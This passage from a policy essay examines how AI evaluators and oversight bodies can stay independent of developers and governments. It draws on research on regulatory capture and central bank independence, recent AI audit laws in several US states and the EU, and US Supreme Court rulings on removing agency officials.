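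It may also help to separate the people who check a product before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, assume that large favours are disproportionately hard to hide, so a single monitor can hide its favours more easily by spreading them over both occasions. Two separate monitors cannot do this, and the second may expose the first one's deal. Canada's transport department used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and investigate crashes. The government created a separate board for investigations because of worries about the department's independence.

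AI does not yet separate evaluators from investigators. METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models in 2026 and later investigated the company's agents. This is not improper, but an investigator who has evaluated a company's models may one day have to judge whether their own evaluations were good enough.

Splitting oversight between two bodies requires two teams and two sets of access to the developer, and much of their work will overlap. Hiriart and colleagues also mention earlier research in which total bribery rises because several officials with power over the same firm each demand a bribe. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, raise another objection, drawn from the work of the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In a field as complex as finance, even a well-meaning regulator may lack the expertise to make good rules. Dividing a small pool of experts between two bodies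 could leave both more dependent on the industry. This objection applies with some force to AI, where qualified evaluators are scarce. If both bodies rent their AI monitor from the same supplier, the separation won't protect them from that supplier.

### Capture without payment

Larger rewards help only when a monitor knows that it is hiding something. Moss and Carpenter describe *cultural capture*, the legal scholar James Kwak's term for when regulators absorb an industry's way of seeing the world and come to believe that they serve the public best by doing what the industry wants. A university that depends on the industry's money can produce the same effect indirectly by training the regulator's experts.

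The best evidence about AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and asked for examples.

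*Agenda-setting*, or influencing what officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. One expert complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated images as the main test of ethical AI, although it covers very little of the harm. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, which they know far better than anyone else.

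Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and universities often need companies' computers to study large models. Seven experts mentioned the status of people in the industry. Executives dismissed outside critics as out of date, and politicians enjoyed being seen with a famous technology boss.

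Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, rather than the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler described. Only three discussed using regulation to limit competition, and one of them thought it hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

The numbers measure what experts worried about, not how much any of it changed policy. A list of possible influences may have prompted some answers, and industry staff might have described the same meetings differently. The interviews were about lawmaking rather than model testing, but the same methods could work on evaluators. A developer that decides which documents an evaluator sees and which tests count as normal may get a lenient report without asking for one.

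A 2026 version of this concern is that evaluators think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues object that plans for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state would license to assess AI, mostly concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. They point out that the same model may need an independent check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. Checks on the model alone would miss this difference. They propose that lawmakers, rather than evaluators, decide which risks require a check.

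It is hard to tell how much of this is capture. Evaluators may agree about catastrophic risks because the evidence supports their view, and some of Kalkar's colleagues work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from a broader remit. Lawmakers can also have their agendas set by others, so their decisions would not fully solve the problem. Moss and Carpenter's suggestions include hiring regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing a devil's advocate inside the agency. An AI oversight body could do both fairly cheaply.

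### When the government is the captor

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants to hear the truth from its agency. They admit that this is an oversimplification, and for AI it could be a serious one. The government should reward honest reports, but it may want to suppress them because it hopes a national champion will succeed, or because it uses the model itself and prefers not to publish the model's faults.

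Governments also have more efficient tools than secret favours. A ministry can legally cut an oversight body's budget or end its contract, and the body loses every dollar the ministry withholds. The ministry can also classify an unwelcome finding, so outsiders never learn what the monitor found even if it reported honestly.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe the American government's power over AI developers in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers in 2025, and the executive branch also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. The essay's main concern is that a developer might train a model to favour the officials who hold this power, perhaps without being asked. The government bodies best placed to look for such a bias are also part of the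 executive branch, and their evaluations are classified. They have much less reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors than for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, which seems sensible, though the team would depend on Congress for its budget.

Procurement terms are a more open way to influence what a model says. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order doesn't regulate models sold to private customers. Supporters argue that officials need accurate answers, that some models had altered historical facts for the sake of diversity, and that a buyer may decide what to buy. Critics reply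 that there is no agreed test of neutrality, so officials could use the requirement to punish answers they dislike. They also say a developer might change its model for everyone rather than keep a separate version for the government.

These objections would matter even more if the government were buying an AI monitor. A government can reasonably tell a monitor what to examine, since somebody has to define its mandate, but telling it what to find would be capture. A "neutrality" requirement could do either, depending on who judges whether the monitor meets it.

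The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 involved open threats. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The administration then told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

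Anthropic was defending its own terms of use, so it was not acting as an independent monitor, and the Pentagon had a fair point about who should make military decisions. But a government could treat an oversight body the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic after an unwelcome report. A small body whose main customer is the government would find it much harder to refuse its demands and pay for a lawsuit.

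### Often alleged, seldom shown

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Critics see that a decision suits an industry and conclude that the industry must have arranged it. In an often-quoted 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was an interested observer's prediction and doesn't prove that the commission did so.

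Another standard example is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the radio spectrum, which many people blame on established broadcasters. Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. A rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 6 is still worth keeping if capture wastes 3, but not if it wastes 5. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare and that many agencies resist the worst kinds of influence. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because people who trust a monitor's approval may take fewer precautions than if nobody had checked the model, so a mistaken approval can do more harm than no approval.

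By Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry captures regulation when it intentionally and repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The public interest is hard to define in AI policy, where the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. It is easier to judge whether a monitor has been captured if its mandate is narrow, such as reporting whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

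If a monitor drops a serious finding from its draft after the developer comments on it without giving a good reason to remove it, that might be good evidence of capture. It would also be suspicious if a monitor became more lenient just before its contract came up for renewal, while other monitors testing the same model did not. Messages from the developer asking for the change would make the case much stronger. A lenient report alone proves little, because the model may be safe.

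METR admitted that worries about future access affected its drafting, which is evidence of dependence. To show capture, someone would also have to find that METR's conclusions had moved in OpenAI's favour and that OpenAI had worked to move them.

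## Legal protection: what statutes can secure

METR worried about losing access to developers partly because it had no legal right to that access. A statute could give evaluators such a right, and governments have long written similar protections for central banks and regulators. Economists have scored hundreds of central bank laws for independence and compared the scores with inflation, which gives a rough idea of how much a law can achieve.

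### What goes into a protective statute

A protective statute usually starts with a mandate, which gives a body grounds for refusing to do anything else. The European Union's treaties make stable prices the main objective of the European Central Bank. If the bank also had to pursue full employment and fast growth, it could justify almost any interest rate, including the one finance ministers want.

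Under the same treaties, governments promise not to try to influence the bank's decision-makers, who may not seek or take instructions from them. The ban on seeking instructions is useful because it forbids a governor who hopes to please a minister from asking what the minister would like.

A monitor also needs the power to make some decisions itself. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since the late 1990s. The Treasury can overrule it in "extreme economic circumstances", though no government has ever done so. This requires a public order, which lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

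Budget rules protect an oversight body from ministers who would cut its funding rather than overrule its decisions. The US Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, mainly interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress has no annual grant to cut. Statutes also commonly restrict when officials can be dismissed, though in the United States this protection depends on the Supreme Court as well as Congress.

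These rules are only as durable as the law that contains them. Changing the European Central Bank's mandate takes the agreement of all 27 member states. But independence does not always require a law that is hard to amend. Germany's Bundesbank was the model of an independent central bank before the euro, even though a simple majority in parliament could have rewritten its law. The German public's dislike of inflation probably protected the bank more than the law did.

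### Turning a law into a number

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 questions, each from 0 to 1. On objectives, for example, a law scores 1 if price stability is the main goal and the bank has the final word when this goal conflicts with the government's other aims. It scores 0.4 if price stability is listed alongside a goal that may conflict with it, such as full employment, and 0 if the law lists goals but omits price stability.

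They then sorted the answers into four groups and weighted them:

Score = 0.20G + 0.15P + 0.15M + 0.50F

G covers the governor's appointment, term and dismissal. P covers who makes monetary policy and who wins disputes about it. M covers the central bank's mandate, and F covers limits on its lending to the government. F gets half the weight because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money.

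Suppose a central bank has G = 0.6, P = 0.5, M = 0.6 and F = 0.4. Its score is 0.12 + 0.075 + 0.09 + 0.20, or about 0.49. The strictest possible limits on lending (F = 1) would raise this to about 0.79, while perfect protection for the governor (G = 1) would raise it only to about 0.57. Someone who thought governments mostly control central banks by threatening governors would give that protection more weight and might rank countries differently.

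In the 1980s West Germany scored about 0.7, the United States about 0.5 and Japan less than 0.2, yet Japan had lower inflation than the United States.

Two recent datasets extend this work. Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025) applies the original method to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and uses 42 criteria, including some on the bank's finances and reporting duties.

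Gilardi adapted the method to regulators. His index has five equally weighted parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of its own finances and organisation, and its powers. The score for each part is an average of several answers.

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi compared agencies in 17 countries and seven sectors. Agencies overseeing telecoms, electricity and financial markets tended to have more legal independence than those overseeing food safety, medicines or the environment. One explanation is that governments grant independence to reassure investors, who won't pay for power stations unless they trust the government's promises, though Gilardi's later comparison with central banks casts some doubt on this. AI oversight looks more like food safety than electricity in this respect.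 If the pattern holds, governments will tend to give it weak legal protection.

### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which combined two earlier indices of central bank independence for 16 rich countries and compared them with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

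Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced central bank governors was a better guide to inflation. A law probably matters less where officials routinely ignore it.

Larger datasets have since made legal independence look more useful in poorer countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. The effect was stronger in democracies but also appeared elsewhere.

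In a 2010 review of 59 studies, Klomp and de Haan found that central bank independence reduces inflation, even after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. But when they analysed more than 100 countries themselves that same year and let the effect vary by country, they found a significant effect in only a minority of them.

### Three reasons for doubt

Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that researchers had mistaken central bank independence for a cause of low inflation. He thought inflation stays low where powerful groups, especially banks, oppose it and can influence politicians. These groups also want an independent central bank, so independence and low inflation appear together even if neither causes the other. Posen measured this opposition indirectly, using features such as the structure of the banking industry, the strength of federalism and the number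 of political parties. Once he took it into account, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation.

The same confusion could arise in a country that passes a strict AI law after a frightening incident. Developers there may behave more carefully because customers and voters are alarmed, but people would credit the law. If the alarm faded, the careful behaviour and political support for the law might fade too.

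Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, compared 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. After they allowed for other possible causes, such as openness to trade and how much a government needs inflation as a source of revenue, central bank independence explained very little of the difference in inflation between countries.

Comparisons between countries always leave room for such doubts, so Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) looked at what happened within countries after they changed their laws. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* groups countries by how strongly institutions such as courts and legislatures constrain the government. Reform lowered inflation most where these constraints were moderate. Where they were already strong, policy was usually reasonable before the reform, which left less to improve. Where they were very weak, the government could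 ignore the new law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more legal independence in the 1990s and went on to have one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

They also describe a *seesaw effect*, in which a government that can no longer use one policy to reward its supporters turns to another. After losing control of the central bank, for example, it may increase public spending.

Legal independence for central banks therefore seems to lower inflation somewhat in countries where the government must take its laws seriously but would still be tempted to misuse monetary policy. The effect is probably much smaller than early comparisons suggested. Countries with strong constraints gained little from central bank reform, but their courts and legislatures had long restrained their governments. The United States and Europe might gain more from AI oversight laws, since few comparable rules yet restrain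 AI developers.

The seesaw effect is a more direct warning, because a developer that can't influence its auditor may be able to change what the auditor checks.

### Audits required by Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires.

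From January 2028 the audit is compulsory for companies that have trained a very large model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor also has a legal right, which METR lacked, to see all material reasonably necessary for its work. The developer can still make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copies or notes.

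The auditor checks only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which largely means whether it has followed a safety framework that it wrote itself. The developer may change this framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework requires four weeks of testing before each release and the auditor finds that the developer spent only two, the developer could lower the requirement to two weeks and pass the next audit while still testing for only two, though the public would be able to see the change.

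The auditor cannot delay a release. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer that loses $50 million for each week of delay would lose $3 million in about ten hours.

Strict requirements also leave fewer auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. This is sensible for clients, but it also means developers will help decide which firms get the experience they need to qualify.

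### Approved verifiers in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 takes a voluntary approach. The state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one.

The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that the governor approved this bill on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Kalkar and colleagues also report that California enacted it in September, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed.

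The confusion is understandable because the bill changed almost completely before it became law. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft had the attorney general designate private bodies that could certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Another draft created a state commission on AI safety. Legislators dropped both ideas. The AI Frontiers essay describes the liability shield from the early draft. Under the final law, an audit that met the standards is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case.

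The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). California's Government Operations Agency then has until the start of 2028 to write the rules for designation. The agency must consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. This requirement comes close to banning developers from instructing IVOs, and Illinois has no equivalent. The company may pay an IVO at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

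California's companion law covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company until 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. The auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the company it audited.

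AB 1405 does protect auditors from the state. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give it written reasons and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

Connecticut gives its officials more freedom. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that will approve up to five IVOs from October 2027 and end in March 2031. The state's consumer protection commissioner can revoke an approval if a verified model causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This gives IVOs a reason not to be lenient. But the commissioner can also revoke approval after deciding that the IVO's participation "would not be in the public interest", a power that could as easily be used against an IVO that embarrasses the government. The programme also depends on the money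 the legislature makes available.

IVOs in Connecticut also help define their own mandate. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. If a developer's model passes, the developer can use the result as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage covered by the check, but not against the state. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections the IVO required. An IVO's demand for corrections therefore has some force, even though the IVO cannot force anyone to comply.

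### Public authorities in Europe

The European Union relies more on public bodies. Its AI Act (2024) requires every member state to appoint authorities that exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give these authorities enough money and staff, and report to the European Commission every two years on whether they have done so.

This is weaker than the Union's rules for data protection authorities, which must have "complete independence" and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act does apply a stricter standard to high-risk systems used by police, border officials and courts. Member states must assign oversight of these systems to their data protection authority or to another body with equivalent guarantees. Legislators evidently took more care where the government uses the AI.

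The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general models, and national authorities have little power over them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for one violation in Illinois. The EU treaties forbid national governments to instruct the Commission, but nothing similar protects the AI Office from the commissioners above it, who also want Europe's AI industry to grow.

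Developers can sign the Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose serious risks to society. But a developer can do without outsiders if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 working days is one example of an adequate search. Since the developer runs the search and writes the terms, it has some influence over whether anyone suitable applies.

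Binding law is scarce elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI provisions they catalogued in twenty jurisdictions had binding legal force. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require licensed IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, so a political appointee might still take away the licence of an IVO that is independent of every developer.

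According to a BillTrack50 summary, the July version also let the Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it overrode some state laws on audits and incident reports. Kalkar and colleagues note that an earlier discussion draft gave IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Such immunity would stop a developer from using legal costs to intimidate a small IVO, but it would also stop people from suing an IVO whose carelessness harmed them.

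Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Two rival proposals would go further. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None of the three had become law by early December.

### Scoring the AI laws

The table uses a short version of the central bank index to show which protections these laws lack. It scores the Illinois law, California's SB 813 and OpenAI's promise, made after the ChatGPT episode, to block launches based on qualitative warnings. A text gets a full point for a protection it clearly provides and half a point for one it partly provides.

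| Protection | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined mandate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ban on instructions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Power to stop a release | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rules that protect the monitor's money | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High bar for amendment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Illinois gets a full point for its mandate because its law lists what the auditor must report. California leaves more of this to the agency and the independent verification organizations (IVOs). Both states let the developer pay for the review but forbid payment that depends on the result, and either legislature could change its law by an ordinary vote. OpenAI can change its promise whenever it likes. The European Central Bank would score 1 if the same criteria were applied to interest rates instead of releases.

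Neither state's law lets an auditor stop a release. Only OpenAI's promise mentions stopping one, and nobody can enforce it. If the power to stop a release counted for half of the total score, as lending limits do in the central bank index, and the other four protections shared the rest equally, both states would score 0.25 and OpenAI 0.31. Those scores would implausibly suggest that OpenAI's promise protects monitors better than either law.

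Scores also depend on the scorer's judgement. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require independent judgement. A scorer who counted this requirement as half a ban on instructions would raise the state's score to 0.5. *Measuring Central Bank Independence* (Mangano, 1998) found similar disagreements between two respected indices, which often gave the same bank different marks for the same legal feature.

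A bigger omission is that the index doesn't measure whether developers have to use the overseer at all. Illinois and California get the same score, even though Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and California lets them ignore the IVOs entirely. The index has no question about this because it was designed for central banks, which all had established functions already.

These scores measure only statutory text, so they cannot show whether an auditor in Illinois will write an unwelcome report. No audit under the new law has to begin before 2028. The scores are still useful for identifying protections that would be easy to add. Illinois could adopt California's wording on freedom from the company's control, and either state could require a developer to wait 30 days before releasing a model over its auditor's written objection.

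## Appointment, tenure and removal of those in charge

A statute can forbid ministers to instruct the head of a central bank, but a government that appoints a loyal friend does not need to give instructions. Lawmakers try to prevent this with rules about who appoints officials, how long they serve and who can dismiss them.

### What each rule blocks

Splitting appointments among several institutions keeps any one party from filling a body with its allies. Italy's constitutional court has 15 judges, and the president, parliament and the country's highest courts each choose five. A coalition that controlled parliament would still need the votes of at least three judges whom others had chosen. An AI oversight body could let the government, the legislature and a scientific academy each choose a third of its board, though this would achieve little if one party controlled all three.

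An official with a long term may stay in office longer than the government that appointed her. Staggered terms, which end at different times, stop a new government from replacing everyone at once.

An official who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever will decide on it, especially in the last year or two of her first term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board therefore serve eight years and cannot serve again. But an official who has to leave needs another job, and the industry she oversees is often the most likely employer. Some laws make former officials wait a year or two before they work for that industry. This makes a job offer a poor reward for a favour, because the official has to wait for the job and may never get it.

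These rules are worth little if the government can dismiss an official whenever it likes. Many laws allow removal only *for cause*, which usually means incompetence, neglect or misconduct, not disagreement about policy.

Long terms suit AI oversight less well than central banking because AI changes faster. An expert who joined a board for 14 years in 2012, when software that could recognise cats was a notable advance, would have left only this year. Six-year terms without reappointment might be a better compromise. Waiting periods are also a bigger problem in AI, because an evaluator who spends two years away from the newest models may no longer know enough to do the work. If the body relies on an AI monitor, the rules also need to cover whoever can change its instructions or replace it.

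### How long it takes to win a majority

The US Federal Reserve's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One term therefore ends every two years. If a new president has no allies on the board and the first board term ends one year after the inauguration, seats become free in years 1, 3, 5 and 7. The president would need seven years, or most of two presidential terms, to fill the four seats required for a majority. A president who serves only one term would fill two seats.

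Each early resignation can shorten the wait by two years, provided that the seat would not have come up in that time anyway.

| Early resignations | Scheduled vacancies still needed | Time to a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 years |
| 1 | 3 | 5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 3 years |
| 3 | 1 | 1 year |

Something like this happened at the Federal Reserve in 2025. President Trump already had two appointees on the board from his first term. In August Adriana Kugler resigned with less than six months of her term left, and he filled her seat. Later that month he tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. Replacing her would have given him a fourth appointee and a majority in his first year back in office. On the normal schedule he would have waited until early 2028.

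Staggered terms protect a board only if its members stay. A government that cannot dismiss them may still be able to make their lives unpleasant enough that they resign.

### Loyal governors at independent banks

Politicians who lose one means of control often look for another, which Acemoglu and colleagues described as the seesaw effect. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined whether governments respond to legal reforms by putting their own people in charge. They collected data on 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 and used three measures to judge how political each one was.

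The researchers first checked the biographies of central bank governors. An appointment failed this test if the governor came straight from a government job, shared the ruling party's ideology or had a relative in it. Only about 44% of governors had no such tie, and the most common tie was ideology. The researchers then searched English-language newspapers for reports that the government had chosen someone to undermine the bank's independence. Finally, they asked 587 academic economists about governors in their own countries. The 262 who replied considered 61% of the governors politically independent when they took office.

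The index is the share of these tests that an appointment passes. A finance minister who moves straight to the central bank fails the biography test. If the press also calls the move political but most of the economists disagree, the appointment passes one of the three tests and scores 1/3. The average score was 0.55.

Each test has faults. A governor can share the government's ideology without taking its orders. The economists also answered in 2020 about appointments as far back as 1985, so some may have judged a governor's appointment by what he did later. But the index seems to measure something real. Early departures are a common sign of political interference, and governors who scored one standard deviation (0.37) higher were about 32% less likely to leave early.

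Legal independence rose a great deal over this period, but appointments did not become more independent on average. The independence of appointments had no clear link even with the parts of the law that protect a governor's appointment and tenure. Once a central bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, better legal protection for governors was strongly associated with more political appointments. This makes sense, because a governor without power is hardly worth controlling, and a government that can dismiss a governor at any time has less need to choose a loyal one. The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, where outsiders were watching.

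Inflation was also about half a percentage point lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher on independence. Their chance of a government debt crisis while in office was 4.1 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average of 5.5%. Independence had no clear link with banking or currency crises.

Ioannidou and colleagues stress that political appointments may not have caused these problems, because a government running out of money may want a friend at the central bank. They therefore also looked at financial markets in the 11 days around each announcement, when the economy had little time to change. Government bonds returned 0.12% more for each additional standard deviation of independence, while the effect on the currency was tiny and statistically uncertain. The bond result is better evidence of cause and effect, though investors might also take a political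 appointment as a sign of trouble that the government has not disclosed.

A political appointee can also become independent once his allies lose power. Yannis Stournaras went from finance minister to governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014. Prosecutors later brought a case against his wife, which many people saw as an attempt to make him resign. A court took years to acquit her.

Power over releases makes an AI oversight body more worth capturing, so legislators who grant that power should tighten the appointment rules in the same law. The choice of head may matter even more than at a central bank, because AI safety has no equivalent of an explicit inflation target. Where central banks had such a target, their governors' independence made little difference to inflation.

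### The revolving door

People often assume that regulators who later work for the industry must have gone easy on it. The evidence is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used online CVs to follow the careers of American banking regulators. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave for the private sector when enforcement was lax. In fact more left when it was strict. A likely explanation is that banks facing strict enforcement will pay more for people who understand the rules. (This could create a different problem, because regulators would gain from making the rules complicated.)

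DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers who had worked on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's civil cases about misleading accounts. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) found that lawyers who later joined firms defending such cases had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning in court advertises a lawyer's skill. Those based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

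Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality.

One possible reason for the difference is that a trial lawyer shows her skill in public, while few people notice a generous decision on a patent. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed will impress future employers, including the developer. But she also decides how to word a summary or whether a strange result is worth another week of testing, and she could favour the developer in these decisions without anyone noticing. Waiting periods are probably most useful for people who make many such decisions and least useful for junior technical staff, whom an oversight body can't easily replace.

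### What American law now allows

The United States long had the best-known system for protecting officials from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the president. Dozens of other agencies gained similar protection.

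The 2010 Supreme Court case *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* is especially relevant to AI because it was about a body that oversees auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. It ruled five to four that two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional. The board survived, but the commission can now dismiss its members at will, and in 2021 it dismissed the chairman. A federal body that licensed AI auditors might be in a similar position.

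On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it. Agencies use this power when they issue binding rules for companies, decide cases against them or take them to court. The dissenters objected that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that early Americans disagreed about it more than the majority admitted.

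The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. In *Trump v. Cook* it ruled, five to four, that the president may dismiss Fed governors only for cause and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. The president had accused Cook, a governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. The Court did not decide whether this was sufficient cause to dismiss her, so lower courts may yet allow it, but she keeps her seat in the meantime. By contrast, the Court had earlier let the government keep FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter out of office while she challenged her removal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026).

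The Court justified the exception with the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which it took as evidence that the country's founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. An AI regulator could hardly claim the same exception, because AI regulation has no precedent from the founders' time.

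If Congress now created a seven-member AI commission with power to license auditors and stop releases, it could still give the members staggered 14-year terms, but a new president could probably dismiss all seven on the first day. The president could then appoint a majority as soon as the Senate confirmed replacements, instead of waiting seven years for enough terms to expire.

Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the opposition party. According to the Congressional Research Service, such rules could limit the president's control but make an agency slower or even unable to act. This matters for AI oversight because an empty commission would block every model release if developers need its approval, but allow every release if they can proceed unless it objects within 30 days.

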